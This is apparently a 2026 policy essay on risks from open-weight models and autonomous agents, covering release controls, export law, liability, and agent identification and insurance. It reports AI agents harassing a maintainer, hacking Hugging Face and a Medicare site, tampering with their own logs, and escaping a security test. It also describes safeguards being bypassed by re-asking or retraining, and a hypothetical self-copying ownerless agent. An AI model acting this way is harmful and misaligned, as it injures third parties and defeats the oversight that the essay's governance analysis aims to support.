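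Together the tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

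UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

| Model | Average score on ExploitBench | Flaws that gave it full control, out of 41 | Average steps completed on the simulated network, out of 32 |
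|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American closed models | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. So for a criminal who wants a model that will cooperate, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is smaller than it appears in the table.

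The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have done worse at hacking than on general benchmarks because Moonshot trained it on the output of Anthropic's Claude Fable, as the White House science adviser has alleged. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so that output would contain little of it. If this is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into the model's hacking skills, and the test results don't show which explanation is correct.

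### What holding back a release buys

If one developer decides not to publish a model's weights, another will probably publish an equally good model within months. The delay can still help a lot if defenders use the time.

Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of software flaw that earlier models missed, and companies need eight months to fix most of these flaws. Until then, an open-weight model with the same skill would help criminals do 10 million dollars of harm a month. Releasing one after four months would lead to 40 million dollars of harm, and waiting another three months would reduce that to 10 million. But if a rival releases an equally good open-weight model one month into the wait, the total is 30 million, so the delay prevents only 10 million.

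Delay helps less against an engineered virus, because nobody can develop a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet. Governments could use the time to tighten checks on DNA orders, but people who want the virus can wait out the delay.

### Four users

The tools in earlier sections work very differently depending on who is using the model and for what.

Suppose a software company retrains an open-weight model to answer patients' questions and sells it to clinics. Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), and standard tests often miss the change (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). But liability, insurance and reputation all give the company a reason to test the product.

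The EU's AI Act affects the company less. A firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model developer's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes notes that the most dangerous changes need too little computation to count as significant. The developer of a closed model can correct a flaw for everyone at once, but the software company has to install a corrected open-weight model itself, which a clinic or an insurer can require in a contract. Companies that use a modified model only internally, and keep no records, are harder to influence.

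A person who makes sexual images of someone he knows can work alone at home with a free image model. No liability rule or insurer affects him unless the images get out. Bans on "nudification" tools and pressure from payment companies make it harder to find a suitable model, but have no effect once he has one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

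Criminal law mostly reaches a man who makes fake nude images when he shares them, because the victim or someone who knows her may then see them, and he is often easy to identify as a former partner or classmate. If he never shares them, probably nobody will find out. Courts may also strike down American bans on the tools. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, arguing that it violates free speech, and a Techdirt writer who condemns such apps agrees that the law is far too broad.

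The cost of running a model is no obstacle to a criminal group that breaks into companies. If a run costs 50 dollars and one in ten succeeds, a successful break-in costs 500 dollars on average. A charge on computing that doubled this cost would hardly matter beside a ransom of 100,000 dollars. Real networks have defenders, which would lower the success rate, but the group could afford many more failures.

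The group is easier to reach through its victims and its money. Companies can repair their systems, and their insurers can require it. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash can refuse ransom payments. Members also know about each other, so a reward or leniency may persuade one to talk. These measures don't require anyone to know which model the group used, but they work badly if the group lives in a country that will not arrest its members and its victims are too small to afford good security.

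Fines and lawsuits do little to deter someone willing to start an epidemic with a dangerous pathogen, and prison may not deter him either. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but the test does not show whether the answer would have worked.

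According to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. Open-weight models are less than a year behind, so some have probably reached that level since, unless their developers kept the knowledge out. Companies that sell DNA can still refuse to make the virus's DNA, but if someone can make it himself, the remaining protection is his lack of skill, which a good model would reduce.

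| User | Tools that work, and on whom | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Firm selling a modified model | Liability, insurance and reputation, on the firm | Internal use without records; firms with few assets or no presence in the country |
| Person making sexual images at home | Tool bans and payment companies, on suppliers; criminal law, on him if he shares them | Images he keeps to himself |
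| Criminal group | Security and insurance, on victims; refusal of payments, on exchanges; rewards, on members | Groups in countries that shelter them; poorly defended victims |
| Person seeking a pathogen | DNA screening, on sellers; choices before release, on the developer | A skilled person who needs no supplier |

In the first three cases, someone can usually act after the first harm to limit further harm. But a single success in the pathogen case could kill millions, so what the developer does before release matters most in that case.

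### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the dangerous knowledge it learned in training. A developer can instead remove texts on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it, and anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to supply it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They searched the training data for terms linked to biological threats and used a classifier to choose which of the flagged documents to remove. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. When they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text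 about biological threats, roughly 2,500 books' worth. By comparison, ten examples can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that the filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added defences after training, and that they lost little of their other ability. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

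The method has a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A model that has never read about a virus can therefore still help a user who gives it the right papers. It is also unclear how well the results apply to models a hundred times larger, which may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. A developer that discovers such a failure may have to retrain the model from scratch.

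Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can work for whole fields of science, but does little about narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Another group found that a version of filtering did not work on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Hacking is a hard case because people who defend computers need to know how attackers get in. Filtering therefore looks much more useful against someone who wants a pathogen than against a criminal group that wants help with hacking.

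### Safeguards that resist removal

Other researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. They simulate tampering while they train the model, and adjust it so that further training restores harmful skills more slowly. UK AISI says people can undo current versions of these safeguards in minutes by retraining the model on a few dozen examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can defeat any safeguard, so these methods can at most make removal take more work.

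Making a model's safeguards expensive to remove has a limited effect, because only one person has to pay to remove them and can then share the result. Suppose it costs 100,000 dollars to restore a model's knowledge of pathogens. Almost no one would do that alone, but if one wealthy group does and posts the modified model, everyone else can get it for free. Thousands of text models retrained to remove their safeguards are already available. Taking modified models off download sites therefore helps keep it expensive to get a model without safeguards, though it does not affect people who already have copies.

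### Releasing in stages

A developer can first offer a model on its own servers, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. Publication has to come last because the developer can't take the weights back.

A trial period is much more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. Suppose one user in 100,000 discovers a particular dangerous use each month. A three-month trial with 50,000 users then has a 78% chance of revealing it. If only one user in 10 million discovers it each month, the chance is 1.5%. People who plan serious crimes may also avoid a monitored service and wait until they can download the model. Staged release therefore works better against accidents and casual misuse than in the pathogen case. Delaying the download also gives defenders time, as in the earlier example.

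### Tests as a condition of release

A state could forbid developers from publishing a model's weights until it has passed certain tests. Testers should try to make the model dangerous, because some users will try to. UK AISI therefore recommends that auditors have full access to the weights and retrain the model as an attacker would. If auditors tested only the version that the developer plans to publish, they would be measuring safeguards that people can remove in minutes.

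The pass mark should also be stricter for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model can tolerate more dangerous abilities because it can limit access and watch for abuse. They wrote their framework at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, so a leading open-weight developer has accepted the principle, though the framework is voluntary. They also expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes powerful computers and expertise. This holds for people who run the models on their own computers, but UK AISI's $1.19 run shows that renting a large model can be cheap, and not every company that rents one out will check what customers do with it.

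The AI Act already requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. These duties mostly do not apply to developers of smaller models. Özcan and colleagues note that when developers decide for themselves whether to publish, one company may judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes an equivalent model with little testing.

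Even a careful audit can only show that a model is able to do something dangerous. It can't rule this out, because someone may later succeed with a better method where the testers failed. The evidence for all these measures still comes from laboratory experiments, and Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in the field. UK AISI judges filtering training data and full-access audits to be the two most important measures, though it calls its ratings best guesses.

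### Should American safety reviews cover open weights?

The Trump administration runs a voluntary programme that reviews powerful AI models before release. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. In October the government still had not published the programme's rules, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

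The administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in July, and most of the industry objected. According to Techdirt, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft (2026) argued in another open letter that open-weight models spread the benefits of AI and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Open-weight models also help people defend computer networks. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models tried to break into the download site Hugging Face in the summer, the site used open-weight models to help fight them off.

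MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but wants the same reviews for open and closed models. He points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke out of a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason why that should exempt that version from testing.

Reviewing an open-weight model can be useful even though users can remove its safeguards, because a review can test the model without them and judge how the developer acted on what it knew. This is a better answer to critics who call such reviews pointless than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models. MacCarthy's point is true, but the developer of a closed model can notice and respond.

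A review also needs some way to stop a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban the model and enforce the ban through download sites and cloud companies, which American law can reach. He compares this to gun laws, which reduce harm although criminals break them. Such a ban would work on the firm that sells a modified model and on most casual users. But he underestimates how easily others could get the files, since people can pass them directly to each other, as they did with the banned models from Civitai. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would also rely on companies that provide access to models, but as a replacement for export controls.

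### Who loses when access is restricted

Gomes warns that restrictions drive people towards unsupervised channels, citing a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey is evidence that some employees evade bans, but it did not measure how many would have used the tools without a ban, so it cannot show whether the bans reduced use.

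Restrictions would also fall hardest on countries that cannot train their own models. On 14 June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. According to a writer for Just Security, if American developers stopped publishing weights, such governments would build on Chinese models instead, and Chinese progress would probably not slow.

Narrower rules would do much less damage. Rio does not need a model that can design a virus, and a developer could filter that knowledge out of the training data and still publish a model trained on the rest. Filtering would hurt people with a good use for the missing knowledge, such as a vaccine laboratory in a country without its own AI companies. Governments could offer such laboratories monitored access to a stronger model. Gomes also prefers restrictions that come with supervised, subsidised alternatives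 over those that don't, but a country that relies on a foreign service can lose it overnight.

### Are weights speech?

An American law that forbade developers to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech, because programmers use code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

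Commentators disagree about whether the reasoning extends to weights. One Lawfare writer argues that it does not, because weights are billions of numbers that only machines read. Another thinks language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech, given what goes into them. If they were treated that way, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers the free-speech objection to a proposed California safety law quite weak.

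Legislators can write a rule without first settling whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law either way. These protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to require approval of films only if the censor decided quickly, had to justify a refusal, and faced prompt review by a judge. A rule based on measured abilities, such as whether a model helps an amateur make a virus, would also be easier to defend than one that let officials refuse a licence for any reason.

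### Export control and published weights

American export law could treat weights as a controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights fit this category most clearly because they are the technology itself. A Biden administration rule briefly put some weights on the control list but excluded publicly available ones. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025.

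The main obstacle is an exemption for published information. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the rules protect free access to information by not covering software that is already widely available. If the government controlled weights again, a developer would need a licence to send them privately to a laboratory in Shenzhen, but probably not to post them for the whole world, including that laboratory. Closing the exemption for weights would require developers to check who was downloading them. A writer for Just Security objects that this would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

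Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. One of those chokepoints is in China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models. In July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on the export of open weights, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Such limits could affect supply more than any American rule, but releases had not stopped by August, when Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B.

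### A condition the provider could not check

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export law to order Anthropic to deny two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to every foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not observe. The government had heard of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described this as a narrow method that had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

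Anthropic could see accounts, payment details and internet addresses, but none of these shows a person's nationality. A Canadian living in Ohio may have an American bank card and address. If a service had 100 million foreign users and a check that caught 99% of them, one million would still get through, and each would breach the order. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

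The order may also have exceeded the law. Commerce often tells companies privately that they need a licence to deal with particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. A Harvard Law Review piece questions whether letting someone type questions to a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the weights. A legal software company sued on 23 June.

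Fortune (2026) reported that the government soon allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic could check that condition because it knows which organisations it has contracts with. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

On 13 June, while Anthropic's models were unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as having no borders, as a writer in Lawfare noted. Z.ai must have prepared the release before the order, so the order did not cause it, but customers who had lost access to Fable could download a replacement that no government could switch off.

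The nationality of an open-weight model's users would be even harder to check, because after release the developer does not know who has a copy. If a rule forbids some people to use the weights, a cautious developer therefore cannot publish them at all. Legislators who want to allow some releases can instead set conditions that the developer can meet and an auditor can check before release, for example on what the developer removed from the training data and how the model behaves after testers strip its safeguards.

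## Constraining agents that run offline

Whatever a developer does before release, some people who download a model will give it tools and a goal and leave it to act on its own. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs. After Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a roughly 1,100-word attack on his character.

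The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, according to Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The owner had told the agent to fix errors in scientific software, and switched between several companies' models so that no company saw everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

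No outsider could have watched this agent at work, but it did its harm in public and needed an account with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to do it. If it had also run its model on the owner's hardware, no company would have held even a partial record of its activity, but it would still have needed the account.

### Where an agent meets other people

MJ Rathbun ran on its owner's machine and used the internet. Other agents, such as one that reads a firm's documents and schedules its machines, work only inside a private network. Robots and drones can carry the computer that controls them.

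| What others control | Self-hosted agent on the internet | Agent on a private network | Robot or drone deciding on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Email, social media, rented servers | Only those its own firm issues | Registration with a vehicle or aviation authority |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, crypto exchanges | None, unless a person pays on its behalf | Buying the machine |
| Other people's systems | Every site it visits | None, until someone carries its work outside | Satellite navigation, which some machines can do without |
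| Physical parts | A computer | Computers, and any machines it runs | Motors, batteries, sensors, processors |
| Space | None | The firm's own premises | Roads, airspace, other people's land |

An agent's computations may leave no trace outside its owner's machine, but to harm a stranger it has to reach something the stranger owns or uses. Someone can therefore observe most of the agent's harmful acts. Willison recounts that in June 2026, agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI made about 13,000 edits in a week to a dormant German wiki. A moderator noticed and deleted pages without knowing the agents' instructions.

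The person who sees the act may not recognise it as harmful. Each victim of a romance scam reads only his own conversation, and the owner of a badly guarded server may never learn that an agent copied a file from it.

An agent on a private network is the hardest to observe. If it designs a poison, someone still has to buy the ingredients and make the poison. But if it reads employees' private messages, the employees may never find out. Agents inside AI companies pose this problem on a larger scale.

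A robot is easier to observe because it is a physical object. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they knew which car had done it and which company ran it, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice.

People harmed by a self-hosted agent usually know what it did but not who owns it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, argue that investigators can trace a single incident through platform records, payments and court orders, but too slowly to keep up with large numbers of agents. They propose a quicker method for agents that use a model on a company's servers. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent will read. The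 company then searches for the phrase in its logs from the minutes when the agent read it, and finds the account.

An owner could filter out odd phrases, so the investigator can instead use features the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The simple version, which relies on odd phrases, identified the right session almost every time in tests where the owner was not trying to hide. But if the owner runs the model himself, no company has logs to search, and Chocron and colleagues do not cover such agents.

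### The employee, the tiger and the car

After a victim finds the owner, a court still has to decide what the owner owes. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that MJ Rathbun wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. If owners were liable only for what they ordered, the case would depend on a fact that only the owner knows.

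The rule that makes even careful employers pay for their employees' wrongs would cover an agent that does its assigned job badly. But the rule usually applies only if the employee was careless or malicious, and a court can't easily find that software was either. The court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been at fault.

Employers also usually escape liability when an employee acts purely for his own ends. MJ Rathbun's owner could argue that the agent's job was to fix code, not to insult people. An owner would have a better argument if a stranger had hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a web page. An employee can lose his job, his savings or his liberty, so his employer's liability adds to a deterrent that already exists. Those penalties don't deter an agent, so all the deterrence has to come from its owner's liability.

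English and American law has traditionally made the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. The keeper of a tame animal is liable without fault only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous. These rules suit AI agents better than rules that require a court to determine what the agent intended or what its keeper told it to do.

If the law treated agents like tame animals, an owner could escape paying for the first accident. But copies of an agent behave much more alike than dogs do, so a published incident could warn everyone who runs the same model with similar instructions. Strict liability, the rule for tigers, would be excessive for an agent that only sorts photographs. A legislature could reserve it for agents that can spend money, contact strangers or log in to other people's systems.

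The animal rule does not help a victim find the owner, and the owner may have no money. The law on cars deals with both problems. A number plate can be traced to the car's keeper, and compulsory insurance means there is usually money to pay the victim. In Germany the keeper must pay, up to a limit, for harm the car causes, even if he was not at fault. In Britain, insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured drivers or by drivers nobody can trace.

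American legislators have so far concentrated on liability. A bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced in October would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack into systems (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state could do so because it knew whose agents they were (Lopez 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*).

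### A number plate for software

Suppose a state required agents that can spend money or contact strangers to be registered, numbered and insured, as cars are. A woman who sells second-hand furniture registers her agent, receives a number for it and buys insurance. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of doing 20,000 dollars of harm, the insurer expects to pay 200 dollars a year and might charge her 250. The agent then crashes a competitor's website by sending it too many requests. The competitor finds the agent's number in the requests and uses the registry to identify the owner, whose insurer pays for the damage. This works well when the owner is willing to register.

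Registration is harder to enforce for agents than for cars. A car is large, has a serial number, and cannot be copied quickly. The furniture seller can copy her agent in minutes and switch it to a different model the same afternoon. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that described its own character. A registry would have to decide how much an agent can change before it needs a new number.

The registry could avoid this question by registering the owner's secret key, which the agent uses to sign its messages. The key stays the same whatever software uses it.

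The police can see that a car has no plate, but a website's staff often cannot tell an unregistered agent from a person. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) explains that some agents act inside the customer's own browser or phone, so the service sees an ordinary logged-in customer. If registration and insurance cost 300 dollars a year and an unregistered agent has a one in a thousand chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 300,000 dollars to make registration worthwhile.

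A license plate also shows which car was at the scene. An agent's ID number is only text, so anyone could copy it into their own requests. A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge, but it does not show which agent acted if several share a key, and it identifies the wrong person if the key has been stolen.

The owner's logs might settle the matter, but the owner can change them, and perhaps the agent can too. According to Lopez, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records during the Hugging Face incident. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a survey by the security firm Arkose Labs in which only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

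A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by making the registered owner responsible for everything signed with the key until he reports it stolen. The victim would not have to prove which agent acted, and the owner would have a reason to guard the key. The law would still need to protect owners who could not reasonably have known about a theft.

### Refusing agents that don't identify themselves

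Since the state cannot spot unregistered agents, the people who deal with those agents have to ask for identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one conversation or one continuing job. The identifier could link to information such as who runs the system, its past incidents and the agent that created it.

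The identifier need not reveal the owner's name to everyone. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. With a bank as the intermediary, a purchase could work like this:

1. The owner proves who she is to the bank, which issues a certificate that links a number to her agent's key.
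2. The agent sends a shop an order, the certificate and a signed note of what the owner allows, such as purchases up to 200 dollars this week.
3. The shop sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it with the secret key. This shows that the agent holds the key and has not merely copied the certificate.
4. The shop checks the order against the owner's permission and its own limits, then issues a receipt.
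5. If the agent causes harm, a court can order the bank to name the owner.

The shop can refuse an order from any agent that has no certificate. It doesn't need to investigate the agent or know how the agent chose what to buy.

Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests requiring identifiers mainly where agents can do the most harm, such as in large payments and telephone calls. If a telephone company required them, police investigating scam calls could trace each calling agent back to the agent that created it. The paper advises against entirely excluding agents that lack identifiers. It does not settle how people who run their own agents would get one, but suggests Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites, as a possible model.

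Loosemore has a stricter rule for signed requests, "No signature, no entry". Applying it to every agent today would mostly turn away legitimate ones. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, classed 77.4% of the agent sessions it observed as legitimate, but 97.7% of those carried no verified information about the agent or whom it represented. For every 1,000 agent sessions, a shop that refused all agents without such information would turn away about 756 legitimate sessions and at most 226 others.

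For agents that do not declare themselves, Loosemore recommends limits on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for the person's approval, and a way to undo the result. These limits apply to people too, so a shop does not have to work out whether a customer is human. They are probably the best protection against a hidden agent, but they inconvenience everybody and do little when the harm is hard to reverse, as when a secret is published.

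Identifying agents has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them, and one study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Standards bodies have not settled the technical questions. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) asks in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what identifying agents would reveal about the people they act for.

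Legislators could also reward owners who identify their agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. These agents would have to show websites that they have valid authorisation, according to his office's summary (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says certain large platforms would have to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user". But CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a list of companies that sell agent software, so it is unclear how someone who built an agent at home could join.

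### Money an agent can lose

A certificate identifies the agent's owner, but a trading partner may not want to sue that owner, especially abroad. The partner could instead demand a stake, a bond that the owner loses if the agent breaks the agreed terms.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add a stake to the problem of sellers who cheat and start again under a new name. In simplified form, an agent has no reason to cheat if

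gain from cheating ≤ (value of the old name − value of a new name) + cost of restarting + stake

Suppose an agent holds 5,000 dollars of its customers' money, and taking a new name would cost it 200 dollars. It needs a stake of at least 4,800 dollars to make stealing that money unprofitable. At 6% interest, locking up the stake costs an honest owner 288 dollars a year. A better reputation also attracts more money that the agent could steal, so the stake may have to grow.

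Someone also has to decide whether the agent broke the terms. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, customers pay into an escrow account and a chosen evaluator decides whether to release or refund the money. This arrangement suits tasks with a checkable result, such as converting a file, better than tasks that involve judgement.

By late 2026, developers had put registries of agents into use, but stakes were mostly still proposals. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a system that records agents' identities and reviews on public blockchains. By 13 May it had more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains, where only 3%, 4% and 15% of registrations had a valid file and at least one working address.

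Faking a review typically cost less than six cents, and between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being fake. The part of ERC-8004 meant to record independent checks, including checks backed by stakes, was not yet running on the main networks. Later work was still at the design stage. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (October 2026) proposes that providers register promises about what their agents will not do.

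Shambaugh had no contract with MJ Rathbun, so only GitHub could have required a stake on his behalf. Unless GitHub could tell agents from people, it would have had to require a stake from human volunteers as well.

### Agents with no owner, and their copies

Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy that moves money into a wallet only it controls, rents a server and copies itself there. Lopez says nobody has documented such a system, but existing technology would allow one. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun was unknown to the public but could still shut it down. In a more ordinary case, an owner could die and the agent could keep running on a server he had paid for in advance.

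*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares ownerless agents to ships. In maritime law, a claimant can often sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it even if the owner never appears. The equivalent for an agent would be to seize its money, which helps victims only if the agent has some and a court can reach it. A security deposit or compulsory insurance would make sure there was money within a court's reach, but an agent nobody registered would probably have neither.

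Identifiers could expire unless a person renewed them every 90 days. An agent whose owner had died would then lose access to services that require an identifier, even if nobody noticed the death. The law could also require companies that rent out servers to identify their customers and to suspend an agent on request. An expiring chip licence would have a similar effect in a data centre. When nobody finds the owner, a fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau could pay victims with money from registered agents' insurers, although careful owners would then be paying for careless ones.

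Enforcement is harder when an agent can copy itself. If an agent runs on 100 machines and the authorities shut down 95 of them, the remaining five can restore the original number by making 19 copies each. If all the copies share a key or a wallet, revoking the key or freezing the wallet locks them all out at once. If the owner is liable for every copy, nobody has to prove which one did the harm.

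Copies that use new names can escape this, so sites have to treat them like any other unidentified agent. Copies that use stolen names are worse, because the evidence points to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues (2024) therefore say that identifiers should probably never be the only evidence. Refusing service does not switch off copies running on hacked computers, so the owners of those computers have to find and remove them.

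### Drones in a war

In peacetime, drones fit the model of cars fairly well. The United States requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier and their position, so police can trace a drone overhead to its owner. In a war, armies have strong reasons to hide this information.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than 100 drones launched from trucks. Ukraine's security service said that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets itself, using a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor. Both statements come from a country at war, and neither shows how often drones attack without human approval.

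Most of the tools for governing agents fail when the agent runs offline. An attacking drone does not need an account, a payment or consent that someone could refuse. Jamming its radio link does not stop it if it can finish the flight alone. Suppliers can restrict processors, but the V2U's came from the ordinary commercial market, and even an expiring chip licence would last longer than a single flight.

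International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, so a claim for compensation does not depend on whether a soldier or a program chose the target. Payment may still have to wait for a peace settlement. Wreckage from a drone strike can often show who made the drone, but usually not whether a person approved the strike, because the same drone may be able to strike with or without approval. Enforcing a treaty that banned only strikes without human approval would therefore depend on records kept by the army that launched the drone.

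## Where conduct has to be observed

A ban on drone strikes that no person approved works only if someone can see the attacking army's records, whereas a neighbour can sue over a fire from a burn barrel even though nobody was watching it. A legislator can leave conduct unwatched if

- the harm appears while someone can still act on it,
- investigators can trace it to whoever caused it,
- that person or firm can pay or be punished, and
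- society can make good the damage.

A legislator can also leave conduct unobserved if the conduct requires a scarce input that the state can limit. If any of the four conditions fails and there is no such input, somebody has to observe the conduct itself.

### A breach that nobody noticed

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

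OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

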